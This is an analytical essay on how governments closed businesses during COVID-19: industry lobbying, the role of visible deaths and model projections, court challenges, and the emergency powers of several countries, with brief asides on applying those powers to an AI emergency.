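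Political access therefore gave the meat companies a quick hearing, a favourable order and help in disputes with local officials, but it did not make them immune to closure. It probably had the most effect where the health department was small and accepted the federal claim without questioning it. Those cases would be hard to find in the record, because a county that never issued a closure order had no order to defend.

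### Airlines and closed borders

Governments closed their borders to passengers, which had much the same commercial effect on airlines as grounding them. The United States barred most foreign travellers from China on 2 February 2020 and from most of Europe on 13 March. EU leaders agreed on 17 March to stop non-essential travel into the bloc, and Australia and New Zealand shut out nearly all non-residents within days. Airlines could still fly, and some carried cargo in their empty passenger cabins.

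By mid-April 2020 American airports were screening about 4 per cent as many passengers as a year earlier. Over the whole year, worldwide passenger traffic was about two-thirds lower than in 2019, and international traffic about three-quarters lower. Border rules do not account for all of this, because domestic American flights kept running and also lost most of their passengers.

The airlines offered little resistance at first. American, Delta and United announced on 31 January that they would suspend flights to mainland China, the same day the US government announced its restrictions. American's pilots had already sued the company to stop the flights. Trade bodies criticised some of the later bans, but by then overturning them in court would have restored little traffic.

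Business opposition grew when customers were ready to return. On 8 June the United Kingdom, which had left its borders open throughout the spring, began requiring most arrivals to quarantine for fourteen days. As the summer season started, British Airways, easyJet and Ryanair asked the High Court to review the rule. From 10 July the government exempted travellers from dozens of countries, and the airlines dropped the case. Ministers were already under pressure from holidaymakers and other governments, so the lawsuit was at most one of several reasons for the change.

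American airlines concentrated on getting federal aid. The CARES Act, the relief law of 27 March 2020, set aside 25 billion dollars for the wages of passenger airline staff and a similar sum for loans. In return, the airlines could not impose layoffs before the end of September and had to accept limits on executive pay and share buybacks. Congress renewed the payroll support twice, bringing the total to about 54 billion dollars. Most other American businesses had to apply to general loan programmes. The Cato Institute suggests that political incentives may have made it easier for some industries, including passenger airlines, to win funds reserved for them.

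### The cruise lines

Some of the first large outbreaks outside China happened on cruise ships. The *Diamond Princess* in Japan and the *Grand Princess* off California had about 800 cases and ten deaths between them. The American government had to fly home or disembark more than 2,000 passengers and quarantine them at federal sites, and it had no hospitals of its own set aside for the purpose. Misrahi (2023), in *All Hands on Deck*, argues that this burden strongly influenced what came next. Misrahi, a government lawyer who works with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, tells the story from the agency's side.

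On 14 March 2020 the CDC issued a no-sail order that halted cruise ships in American waters for 30 days. The agency had previously stopped only individual ships, and rarely, after inspections found serious faults. But the main trade body, the Cruise Lines International Association, had announced a voluntary 30-day suspension the day before. The order at first applied to ships that had not joined that suspension.

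The cruise industry's association extended its own suspension in June and again in August, and each time the CDC then extended its order. Until the end of October 2020, the government was mostly requiring what the industry had already decided to do. The two sides still disagreed over details. Cruise lines submitted response plans that the CDC found inadequate, and the agency accused some lines of holding social gatherings for crew and keeping crew bars open. Carnival and one smaller operator withdrew their ships from American waters, so the order no longer applied to those ships.

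Unlike the airlines, the cruise lines got almost no help from Washington. The CARES Act limited its large-company loan programme to businesses organised in the United States with most of their employees there. Carnival is incorporated in Panama, Royal Caribbean in Liberia and Norwegian in Bermuda, and their crews come mostly from other countries. Misrahi notes that even the ships sailing from Florida were all registered abroad. These arrangements had lowered the companies' taxes and labour costs for decades. In April 2020 Carnival had to borrow 4 billion dollars from private investors at 11.5 per cent interest, with its ships as security.

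The conflict became serious after the ban ended. On 30 October 2020 the CDC replaced it with a conditional sailing order, which let ships return in four phases. Operators had to set up testing for their crews, test their precautions on a simulated voyage, and obtain a certificate before sailing with passengers under restrictions. The agency did not publish instructions for the second phase until 2 April 2021. Misrahi attributes the delay to shortages of testing equipment, the change of administration and the time needed to consult. The trade association called the new instructions "largely unworkable" and complained that they aimed at zero risk, a standard the government applied to no other industry. Some companies threatened to move their ships out of the country.

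Florida, rather than a cruise line, sued the CDC on 8 April 2021. In its announcement, *Governor Ron DeSantis, Attorney General Ashley Moody Announce Lawsuit Against Biden Administration*, the Florida Governor's Office (2021) listed the harm to the state as lost earnings, unemployment, falling port revenue and lower tax receipts. In *State of Florida v. Becerra* (2021), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida recorded that the state had paid about 20 million dollars in benefits to former cruise workers since the pandemic began, against less than half a million in a normal year, and expected to lose about 82 million dollars a year in sales tax while the closure lasted. Texas tried to join the case, claiming that its cruise industry had lost more than 20,000 jobs and 1.5 billion dollars in wages, according to the National Sea Grant Law Center. Texas blamed those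 losses on COVID-19 as a whole, so the figures overstate the effect of the orders.

On 18 June 2021 the judge found that Florida would probably win and granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. The main issue was a 1944 law that lets the federal government make regulations it judges necessary to stop disease from entering the country or crossing state lines. The next sentence of the law lists measures such as inspection, fumigation and pest extermination. The judge read that list as a limit on the general power, and held that the CDC could not use the power to keep a fleet from sailing until each ship met a long series of conditions. The court also objected that the agency had asked for public comments, received about 13,000 and never answered them.

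Misrahi disputes several of the court's facts. The judge wrote that operators had to build laboratories on board, but the equipment was a testing machine about the size of a desktop printer. The judge also described the ships as detained, although they could leave American waters at any time. These corrections make the burden look less extreme, but they do not settle whether Congress had given the agency this power.

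The injunction had limited practical effect. The first ship had carried paying passengers under the CDC's rules on 26 June, before the injunction took effect on 23 July. In April the agency had eased those rules by letting ships skip the simulated voyage if 98 per cent of crew and 95 per cent of passengers were vaccinated. After the injunction, the rules became recommendations in Florida, but the cruise lines kept following them voluntarily. Norwegian told the appeals court that it supported the CDC's order and that its main obstacle was a new Florida law barring it from asking passengers for proof of vaccination.

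A cruise line with elderly customers and a damaged reputation had good reason to want strict rules for the whole industry, as long as those rules allowed it to sail. Florida wanted the ships moving and also opposed vaccine requirements. Its lawsuit therefore defended the state's income from the industry more clearly than it represented the wishes of every cruise line. The lawsuit also illustrates structural power, since the industry's importance to Florida's ports and budget gave it the state's support without having to pay for it.

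### What separated the two groups

Necessity explains the core of every list of essential businesses. No state closed its grocers or hospitals, and no amount of lobbying was likely to open a concert hall in April 2020. Necessity also explains why the technology industry mostly kept working, since the federal guidance covered communications and information technology. Much of the industry's staff could work from home anyway. Governments did not shut most of the companies that now lead AI development.

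Officials could close a business more easily when its customers could get what they wanted another way or wait. A reader could order a book online, and a family could postpone a cruise. Meat was a harder case because people could not put off eating, though they could eat meat from cold storage or other plants. The industry's warnings of a shortage mattered because it had to persuade the White House that each closure threatened the supply.

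The contrast between airlines and cruise lines suggests that domestic jobs affected which industries received aid far more than which were restricted. Both industries lost nearly all their passengers, and both had well-connected trade groups. Airlines employed hundreds of thousands of Americans and received government money for their wages, while the cruise companies were legally based abroad, as was most of their workforce. Neither industry could get the borders or ports reopened in the spring of 2020. Employment was not the only difference between them, since airlines also provided a transport network that the country needed to keep.

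Political access mattered most when the other considerations did not settle whether an industry should stay open. Coal companies and gun shops were missing from the first federal list but later won places on it, and political donors did somewhat better in industries for which the federal government had given no guidance. The liquor industry had many lobbyists but failed to get a national designation. Meat companies helped draft an order that the president signed, but its text did not bind county health departments.

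## Visible deaths, and deaths foreseen

Governments closed businesses in 2020 because people were dying of COVID-19, or because ministers expected them to. Deaths that have already happened can be shown on the evening news, but a warning of future deaths is only as persuasive as the prediction behind it, and those deaths never occur if the government succeeds in preventing them.

Deaths put the most pressure on a government when they amount to visible harm, which means that there are many deaths, they come close together in time, people see images of them, and most people agree on the cause. Smoking kills many people, and doctors agree that it does, but the deaths are spread over decades and people don't see images of them. The same four conditions can be checked for any other emergency, including one caused by AI.

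Some COVID-19 deaths were far more visible than others. By 1 June 2020, English hospitals had recorded about 27,200 deaths, but about 45,100 death certificates from all settings mentioned the disease (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*). Care homes accounted for much of the gap. Deaths there happened out of sight of television crews. They peaked on average 13 days later than hospital deaths (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*).

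### The army trucks in Bergamo

On 18 March 2020 a convoy of Italian army trucks drove through Bergamo carrying coffins to crematoria in other cities, because the local crematorium could not keep up. A resident photographed the trucks from a balcony, and news organisations around the world published the picture. Bergamo's main hospital had run short of intensive care beds, and reporters filmed patients breathing through oxygen hoods in crowded wards. On 13 March the death notices in the local newspaper, *L'Eco di Bergamo*, filled about ten pages, several times the usual number.

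The photograph contained nearly everything that makes harm visible. The line of trucks showed that many people had died, and the trucks were needed because the deaths had come faster than the city could handle. By then few people doubted the cause, although three weeks earlier Bergamo's employers had partly attributed the alarming case numbers to aggressive testing.

The picture's effect on policy is harder to establish. Italy had already been in national lockdown for over a week, so the picture cannot explain that decision. The Italian government announced factory closures three days after the convoy, and the British government announced its lockdown two days later. The timing suggests the picture could have influenced both, but there were other pressures. Italian unions were threatening to strike, and on 19 March Italy's recorded deaths passed China's. More likely, the picture made the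 closures harder to oppose. Confindustria, the Italian industrial lobby, was arguing to keep factories open in the same week that the trucks were on front pages.

### The Imperial College projections

Two days before the convoy, when the United Kingdom had reported 55 deaths, a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). It estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

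The researchers adapted a simulation built for planning against pandemic influenza. It used census data to assign simulated people to households, schools and workplaces, then modelled how infection would spread in those places and in the wider community. The results depended mainly on two assumptions. The first was that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others on average, a figure based on the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan. The second was that about 0.9 per cent of those infected would die, an estimate from Chinese cases adjusted for the ages of the British population.

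At that rate of spread, the virus would infect 81 per cent of the population. Britain had about 65 million people, so a rough calculation gives 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 470,000 deaths. This is close to the simulation's result, so a reader who accepted the two assumptions could see the scale of the danger without trusting the rest of the code.

The 510,000 figure also assumed that neither the government nor the public would respond. Ferguson and colleagues called this unlikely, and American phone data later showed that customers were staying away from shops before most lockdown orders arrived. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened without a lockdown.

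Their estimate for a milder policy, which they called mitigation, was more useful to ministers. The sick would isolate at home for seven days, their households would quarantine for fourteen, and people over 70 would reduce their contacts. This would halve the deaths but still leave about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. Demand for critical care beds would peak at at least eight times what hospitals could supply.

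Ferguson and colleagues concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which meant shrinking the epidemic. The entire population would have to reduce its contacts for at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more. They did not weigh the economic cost, and they warned that no government had tried anything so disruptive for so long.

Later data supported the two main assumptions. Knock and colleagues used blood surveys and hospital records to estimate that each early case in England had infected 2.8 others and that 1.0 per cent of infections had been fatal. Several Imperial researchers worked on both papers, so this is not an independent check, but it uses data that did not exist in March 2020.

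People who were in Downing Street at the time dispute the common view that the projections caused the British lockdown. Simmons reports in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown's dodgy models* that Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, told the public inquiry that models did not play a big part, and that written evidence from the data adviser Ben Warner partly supports this. The dates suggest that the projections reinforced a change already under way. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* puts the turning point at 13 March, when it became clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had estimated and that merely slowing the virus risked overwhelming the health service.

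The projections also depended on deaths people had already seen. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they reached their conclusion only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and the UK had doubled the expected demand for intensive care. So Lombardy's full hospitals influenced British policy through the model as well as through television.

### Lockdowns before the first death

New Zealand and South Africa show that a government can act before it has deaths at home. Both announced a lockdown on 23 March 2020, when neither had recorded a death. New Zealand's began late on 25 March, and its first death followed on 29 March. South Africa's began at midnight on 26 March, and officials reported the first death on 27 March.

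Deaths at home were therefore not necessary for a lockdown, but both leaders relied on what had happened elsewhere and on what they expected to happen next. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern said that New Zealand had 102 cases, as Italy once had, and that tens of thousands of New Zealanders could die if the virus spread unchecked. President Cyril Ramaphosa said that South Africa's cases had risen from 61 to 402 in eight days and warned of hundreds of thousands of infections within weeks.

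No government imposed a lockdown in 2020 until the virus had killed people somewhere. China had reported 17 deaths when it decided to seal off Wuhan. Every government that acted later could see the deaths in China, and most could also see those in Italy. New Zealand and South Africa show that a government can act on deaths in another country, but not that it would act on a forecast alone.

New Zealand and South Africa both acted early, but their results differed. New Zealand had recorded 22 deaths by the end of May 2020, while South Africa had recorded about 93,000 by January 2022. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) compared 40 countries during the first wave and estimated that restrictions had worked better in New Zealand than in South Africa.

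### Copying the neighbours

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues tested whether governments were copying one another when they tightened their rules at almost the same time in mid-March 2020 (*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, 2020). They studied 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020, and recorded when each one adopted nationwide school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on internal movement, and public information campaigns.

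Their model estimates how quickly a country adopts a measure that it does not yet have:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX)

Here h(t) is the rate of adoption t days after the country's first confirmed case, and h₀(t) is the baseline rate. X stands for the country's characteristics, including how many other countries in its region have adopted the measure, and β is the weight of each characteristic. The results are hazard ratios, where 1 means no effect and 2 means that a one-unit increase in the characteristic doubles the rate.

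Each additional country in a region that had adopted a measure raised the rate at which others there adopted it by about 32 per cent (hazard ratio 1.32, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). A country's own deaths predicted adoption poorly. The estimate suggested slower action where more people had died, but it was too uncertain to support that conclusion. Countries with more hospital beds per person acted later, perhaps because their governments felt less urgency. *The global viralization of policies* similarly found that schools closed later in countries with well-prepared health systems.

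More democratic countries were slower to adopt restrictions but responded more strongly to what their neighbours did. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that a government unsure whether a measure works may copy others partly to avoid looking like the laggard.

The study is good evidence that a country's own death count did not determine when it acted, but weaker evidence that governments copied each other. People travel between neighbouring countries, so those countries may have faced a similar threat that official case and death counts did not yet show. Their governments and voters were also watching the same reports from Lombardy. The model includes deaths at home but not deaths seen abroad, so it cannot distinguish a government that copied Italy's policy from one that was frightened by reports from Italy's hospitals.

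The result for business was much the same either way. Once most neighbouring countries had closed their restaurants, owners could no longer argue that closing them was an unusual policy, and a minister who kept them open would have had to explain why.

### Public support in the first weeks

The closures were extremely popular at first. In a YouGov poll on 24 March 2020, the day after the British lockdown began, 93 per cent of respondents supported it, an even larger share than in Italy.

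Leaders became more popular too. Approval of Giuseppe Conte's government in Italy rose to around 70 per cent in March, and President Trump's approval rating reached 49 per cent in Gallup's polling that month, equal to his best. Political scientists call this a rally-round-the-flag effect, a surge of support for whoever is in charge when a country faces a sudden threat. The surge did not last everywhere, and support for the restrictions later fell as well.

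The United Kingdom had reported 335 deaths when the government announced the lockdown, so the public backed it before most of the deaths had occurred. However, the polls measured approval of a decision already made, so they do not show that voters would have accepted the same order two weeks earlier. Respondents also did not yet know how long the closures would last or what they would cost. At that point, a company that opposed the closures disagreed with most of its customers.

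### What a week's delay cost in England

The UK's public inquiry published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. Hallett, its chair, called the response of all four governments "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". Ministers had known that in the reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent of the population would be infected, with a very significant loss of life, but they did not act with the urgency this warranted.

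Hallett rejected the argument that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong. She found that the governments had no choice by then, but only because of their own earlier failures. If they had brought in the advisory measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. If they had imposed the lockdown a week earlier, England would have had about 23,000 (48 per cent) fewer deaths in the first wave.

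That figure comes from a model by Knock and colleagues, who fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood surveys in England's seven health service regions, then reran it with different lockdown dates. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced estimated deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400, so it could have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. Locking down a week later raised estimated deaths to about 132,800.

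A simpler method shows why a week matters so much. Arnold and colleagues estimated only how fast confirmed cases grew from one day to the next. Cases rose by about 21 per cent a day at first and by 6 per cent once voluntary distancing took effect, then fell by about 4 per cent a day under lockdown. They then modelled both distancing and lockdown starting a week earlier, which removes seven days of the fastest growth. Those seven days multiplied cases by about 3.8, so without them the later epidemic would have been about a quarter of its actual size.

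Arnold and colleagues' full simulation gave 74 per cent fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. It also cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35, which would have mattered greatly to the firms that had to close. Their death estimate assumes that the same proportion of people with confirmed cases would have died in a smaller epidemic, which is one reason to prefer the more cautious figure from Knock and colleagues.

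### Objections to the 23,000

In a letter to the inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) of the UK's statistics regulator objected to how the executive summary presented the number, because it said modelling had "established" what would have happened. Humpherson had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, who gave evidence on the model, that the scenario moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier along with the lockdown. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for the voluntary measures and the lockdown together, and cannot show how many lives the binding order alone would have saved.

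In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive but maintained that the overall finding rested on all the evidence rather than one model. This is a fair defence of the claim that earlier action would have saved many lives, but a less convincing defence of the number, which the summary had attributed to the lockdown.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two academics who have long questioned the restrictions, went further, arguing in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that the inquiry took its premises at face value. UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average, and a study that found excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier. These results are hard to compare with the 48 per cent. An average across countries mixes lockdowns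 that began at very different points in an outbreak, and an estimate for compulsory measures would leave out the voluntary ones, whose timing the English scenario also changed.

A more specific challenge is that infections may have stopped rising before the lockdown could have had much effect. Wood, Wit and colleagues point out that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April 2020, while Downing Street had expected a peak between 15 and 20 April. Death usually comes a few weeks after infection, so new infections may have stopped rising around 23 March or earlier. Knock and colleagues' model allows the rate of transmission to change course only on the dates of major policy changes, so the effects of changes that people made on their own could appear in its results as effects of government measures.

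The two English scenarios also assume that people would have responded to the measures a week earlier as fully as they actually did. But in the week before 23 March the British public saw the trucks in Bergamo and heard the Imperial projections. Fewer people might have complied before seeing and hearing these, and the earlier measures would then have prevented fewer deaths.

Fewer deaths in the first wave would not necessarily have meant fewer overall. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also acted earlier in the autumn. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry did not claim the UK's total of 227,000 deaths would have been lower. *The Covid inquiry is pushing pro-lockdown myths* (spiked, 2023) gives the example of Czechia, which locked down on 16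 March with few cases, celebrated the end of the virus with a party on Prague's Charles Bridge on 1 July, and eventually recorded just over 43,000 deaths. Czechia's experience is a good reason not to expect one early lockdown to end an epidemic, but it does not count against the estimate for England's first wave, since Czechia's own first wave was small.

### Deaths as a trigger

Waiting for visible deaths makes a closure politically possible, but also late. Ferguson and colleagues estimate that restrictions take two to three weeks to show an effect in hospitals. At the growth rate Arnold and colleagues found for early March, cases multiply about fourteenfold in two weeks. By the time a government sees crowded wards, the epidemic is therefore already much larger than those wards indicate.

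*Report 9* includes a calculation of what a later trigger costs. It assumes that the government closes schools and imposes general distancing whenever new intensive care cases in Great Britain pass a set weekly number, and that the sick and their households stay at home throughout. With each early case infecting 2.4 others, the projected deaths over two years were:

| Weekly intensive care cases that trigger the measures | Projected deaths |
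|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 |
| 100 | 13,000 |
| 200 | 24,000 |
| 300 | 34,000 |
| 400 | 39,000 |

Sixty critically ill patients in a week, spread across a country of 65 million, would not have crowded hospitals or produced a picture like the one from Bergamo. Ministers who closed the economy at that point would have had to rely almost entirely on the forecast. If the measures had worked, the deaths they were meant to prevent would not have happened, and employers could reasonably have asked whether the danger had been real.

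Seeing the deaths in the first wave did not make the British government act faster in the second. Hallett found that ministers had ample warning of the second wave, along with better data and far more testing than in March. A short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the next national one shorter or unnecessary. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, after the prime minister had repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions.

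## The legal powers that already existed

A government that wants to close businesses within days usually needs an emergency power, which is legal authority for the executive to impose measures without new legislation once a stated condition is met. Most governments that locked down in 2020 already had one. Such powers can be compared by who holds them, what triggers them, what they permit, what penalties back them, and who can end them. England, Pennsylvania and Italy closed many of the same businesses in March 2020, but their powers differed on nearly all of these points.

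| | England | Pennsylvania | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Health secretary | Governor | Cabinet, by decree-law; prime minister for the details |
| Trigger | Infection or contamination that threatens public health | A disaster, actual or imminent | "Extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency" |
| What it permits | Restrictions on people, gatherings and premises | Control of movement and of who may occupy premises | Almost anything an ordinary statute could do |
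| Penalty | Fines, starting at £60 for individuals | Criminal prosecution | At first a small fine or up to three months in jail; later fines of €400 to €3,000 and temporary closure |
| Who can end it | Health secretary; either House of Parliament, by refusing approval | Governor; legislature, by resolution | Cabinet; Parliament, by refusing to convert the decree into law |

### England, Pennsylvania and Italy

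The English lockdown rested on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had added the relevant part in 2008, after the SARS outbreak of 2003. That part lets the health secretary make regulations against the spread of infection if the minister considers each restriction proportionate. Both Houses normally have to approve such regulations first. In an urgent case the minister can sign them at once, and they lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. Parliamentary recesses don't count towards the 28 days, so the House of Commons did not vote on the stay-at-home regulations of 26 March until 4 May.

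The better-known Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in less than a week that March, contained a separate power to close premises, but ministers never used it in England. The Act mattered more in Scotland and Northern Ireland, where it gave ministers an equivalent of the public health power that English ministers already had. The government also chose not to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the UK's general emergency law, under which regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The government's reason was that the 2004 Act is a last resort for cases that no other law covers, but the choice also left it under much lighter supervision.

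The businessman Simon Dolan argued in court that the 1984 Act allowed restrictions only on people or places that might be infected, not a lockdown of the whole population. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in December 2020, ruling that the Act's wording was broad enough to cover everyone.

In the United States, the underlying authority is the police power, each state's inherent power to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. Legislatures have passed statutes that give the governor part of this power in an emergency. *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (Donohue, 2020), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's ruling on that state's closures, describes one such statute, which lets the governor declare a disaster emergency and then issue orders with the force of law. A declaration lasts up to ninety days, and the governor can renew it. Governor Tom Wolf first declared an emergency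 over COVID-19 on 6 March 2020, when the state had two presumed cases, and on 19 March he ordered every business that was not "life-sustaining" to close its premises.

The Pennsylvania legislature's power to end an emergency was weaker than the statute's text suggests. Both chambers voted to end the COVID-19 emergency in June 2020, but the state's supreme court held that the governor could veto their resolution, so they needed a two-thirds majority to override him.

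Italy's constitution lets the cabinet issue a decree-law, which takes effect immediately but becomes void from the start unless Parliament converts it into ordinary law within sixty days. The decree-law of 23 February 2020 authorised the prime minister to order any appropriate containment measure, and Parliament converted it in eleven days. A second decree-law, of 25 March, listed the permitted measures, limited each to renewable periods of thirty days, and required the government to report to Parliament every fortnight. The prime minister's own decrees, including those that closed shops and factories, never needed a parliamentary vote. In 2021 the Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement under the second decree-law, in a case that began with a €400 fine for leaving home.

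The trigger for each power determines which other emergencies a government could use it for. The English power covers only dangers involving infection or contamination. Italy's could cover almost any sudden threat, including one from an AI system. Pennsylvania's law also covers man-made disasters, such as industrial accidents and power failures, so a serious AI accident might qualify. But its power to close businesses works through control of premises, and Wolf's order expressly let firms keep operating remotely. A governor could probably close an AI company's offices or data centre in the state, but copies of its software could keep running elsewhere.

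### A five-dollar fine and the American courts

When American businesses sued, the states' lawyers relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). A Massachusetts statute let local boards of health require vaccination when they judged it necessary for public health. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading, the board in Cambridge ordered residents who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated for free. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused and was fined five dollars. He argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law.

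The Supreme Court upheld the law. Justice John Marshall Harlan accepted that a health measure could be so arbitrary or excessive that judges would have to intervene. But he wrote that they should strike one down only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to public health, or was beyond all question an invasion of constitutional rights. The legislature, not the courts, was to decide whether vaccination was the best way to prevent smallpox.

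*The Jacobson Question* (2023), a chapter on the case's use in the pandemic, explains that Harlan's test was at first an ordinary one. Courts in 1905 applied it to many kinds of regulation, and the Supreme Court soon cited the case in a dispute about the sale of milk. Only later in the century did judges develop stricter tests for laws that limit fundamental rights. In April 2020 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, read the case in a new way, holding that in a public health crisis judges should set the stricter tests aside and return to Harlan's. That ruling was about a Texas order that stopped most abortions, but dozens of courts then used the same reasoning to uphold business closures, limits on gatherings and stay-at-home orders. They did so until November, when the Supreme Court turned against that reasoning in a case about religious services.

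*Jacobson* was weak support for a lockdown. Harlan was reviewing a board of health's vaccination order, backed by a five-dollar penalty, under a statute that elected legislators had passed for that purpose. In 2020 governors acted under general disaster laws, and an order could cost a business owner all of the business's income. *The Jacobson Question* criticises the Fifth Circuit for suspending normal review, but accepts that the emergency orders themselves may have been justified.

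For most businesses, however, the choice of standard probably made little difference. Modern courts reserve their strict tests for rights such as worship and speech. A rule that only restricts trade generally survives if it has a rational basis, and in April 2020 judges could easily find one for closing a bar. Firms therefore had some of the weakest constitutional claims of anyone affected by the lockdowns.

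### Two challenges that failed

The Pennsylvania ruling was among the first on business closures, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The challengers were an estate agent, a golf course, a laundry, a land company and the campaign committee of Danny DeVito, a candidate for the state legislature. By the time the court ruled, the state had taken the laundry and the land company off its list of businesses that had to close. The court used a rarely used power to bypass the lower courts and decided the case within three weeks. In that time, confirmed COVID-19 cases in Pennsylvania rose from 851 to 24,199.

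The businesses first argued that a virus was not a "natural disaster". The statute listed hurricanes, floods, earthquakes, fires and similar events, and then any "other catastrophe" that causes damage, hardship, suffering or possible loss of life. Under an established rule of interpretation, general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as the items before them. Donohue replied that the listed events had nothing in common except the harm they did, and that a pandemic did the same kind of harm.

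The businesses also argued that they were outside any disaster area because no one had found the virus on their premises. The court answered that the disease spreads from person to person and that many carriers have no symptoms, so any place where two people could meet was part of the disaster area. It added that a governor who could order the evacuation of a whole district could also take the milder step of closing some businesses. It acknowledged serious economic harm but did not find the closures unduly oppressive when weighed against the lives of 12.8 million residents. It also rejected a claim for compensation, and decided the case by four votes to three.

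These answers are persuasive for a fast-moving epidemic, but they leave the statute with few limits. If natural disasters have only hardship or loss of life in common, a governor could apply the term to a great many problems. *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* (Boucek, Greenberg and colleagues, 2021) is a critique of governors' powers by a group of mostly libertarian and conservative lawyers. It points out that officials had traditionally quarantined only particular people or places that they had grounds to think were infected. No governor had previously tried to shut whole industries. Boucek and colleagues want the law to define an emergency as something a legislature cannot deal with in time, not something it has declined to act on.

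In Kentucky a speedway, a café and a childcare centre sued in June 2020 over the conditions for reopening, and the state's attorney general joined them. They too challenged the governor's underlying authority, arguing that he couldn't declare a statewide emergency until a local agency had judged the situation to be beyond its capabilities. They based this on one definition in the emergency statute, which referred to such situations. In *Beshear v. Acree* (Hughes, 2020), the Kentucky Supreme Court said it would be irrational to consult 120 local agencies in the face of a fast-moving threat. The statute also listed biological hazards by name, which made Kentucky's case easier than Pennsylvania's.

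The café's owner had testified that the six-foot distancing rule left room for only 30 per cent of the usual customers, although the state allowed 50 per cent. The court accepted that some of the businesses might have suffered irreparable harm, but held that this alone could not justify blocking orders meant to protect everyone's health. It faulted only one provision, which had required members of the same household to keep apart at entertainment venues and was no longer in force. Claims Journal's *Kentucky High Court Upholds Governor’s Powers To Fight Virus* (2020) reported that the ruling, issued on 12 November 2020, was unanimous.

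### Japan and Sweden

Japan and Sweden are useful tests of whether governments needed these powers. A 2012 Japanese law, written for pandemic influenza and extended to COVID-19 in March 2020, let prefectural governors ask residents to stay at home and businesses to close during a declared emergency. If a business refused without good reason, the governor could issue a formal instruction and publish its name, but could not fine it. The national government declared an emergency in Tokyo and six other prefectures on 7 April, extended it to the whole country on 16 April, and ended it on 25 May.

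People in Japan responded to the government's requests about as strongly as Americans did to binding orders. *Japan's voluntary lockdown*, which used smartphone location data, estimated that the emergency declaration itself reduced the number of people leaving home by 8.5 per cent, close to the 7 per cent that Goolsbee and Syverson found for American stay-at-home orders. In Tokyo, the requests accounted for about a quarter of the fall in outings. The rest came from what people learned about the epidemic from official announcements and daily case counts.

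Sweden's constitution has no state of emergency for peacetime, and its communicable disease law dealt mainly with infected individuals. The government still banned public gatherings of more than 500 people in March 2020 and then lowered the limit to 50, and restaurants could serve customers only at tables. Otherwise it relied on advice to work from home, keep a distance and avoid unnecessary travel. Shops, restaurants and gyms stayed open.

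Spending still fell by about 25 per cent in Sweden in the first weeks, according to transaction records from a large Scandinavian bank, compared with about 29 per cent in Denmark, which had closed many businesses. But by the end of June 2020 Sweden had recorded more than 5,000 deaths and Denmark, with a little over half the population, about 600. The difference can't be attributed to the lockdown alone, because the virus had probably spread further in Sweden before either country acted, and the United Kingdom had more deaths per head than Sweden despite its lockdown. Sweden's official commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that the country had been right to rely mainly on voluntary measures but should have taken more intrusive measures in the first weeks.

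Legal compulsion was therefore not needed to empty most shops, but it mattered more for businesses whose customers still wanted to come. In Osaka the governor published the names of pachinko parlours (which offer a gambling game similar to pinball) that had ignored requests to close, and some of them then drew crowds. In early 2021, after deciding that persuasion was not enough, Sweden passed a temporary law that let the government close businesses, and Japan introduced fines of up to 300,000 yen, then nearly 3,000 dollars, for businesses that defied an order. A request to an AI company with eager customers might fail in the same way as the requests to the pachinko parlours.

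### Laws written for floods and bombs

Many American emergency statutes date from the Cold War. Massachusetts still relied on its Civil Defense Act of 1950, a response to the Soviet military threat. Kentucky passed its first emergency law in 1952, and much of it originally dealt with enemy attack. The state extended the law to other disasters in 1974 and added biological hazards in 1998. Since 1996, Kentucky's governors have declared about 115 emergencies, for causes including storms, damaged bridges and failing water supplies.

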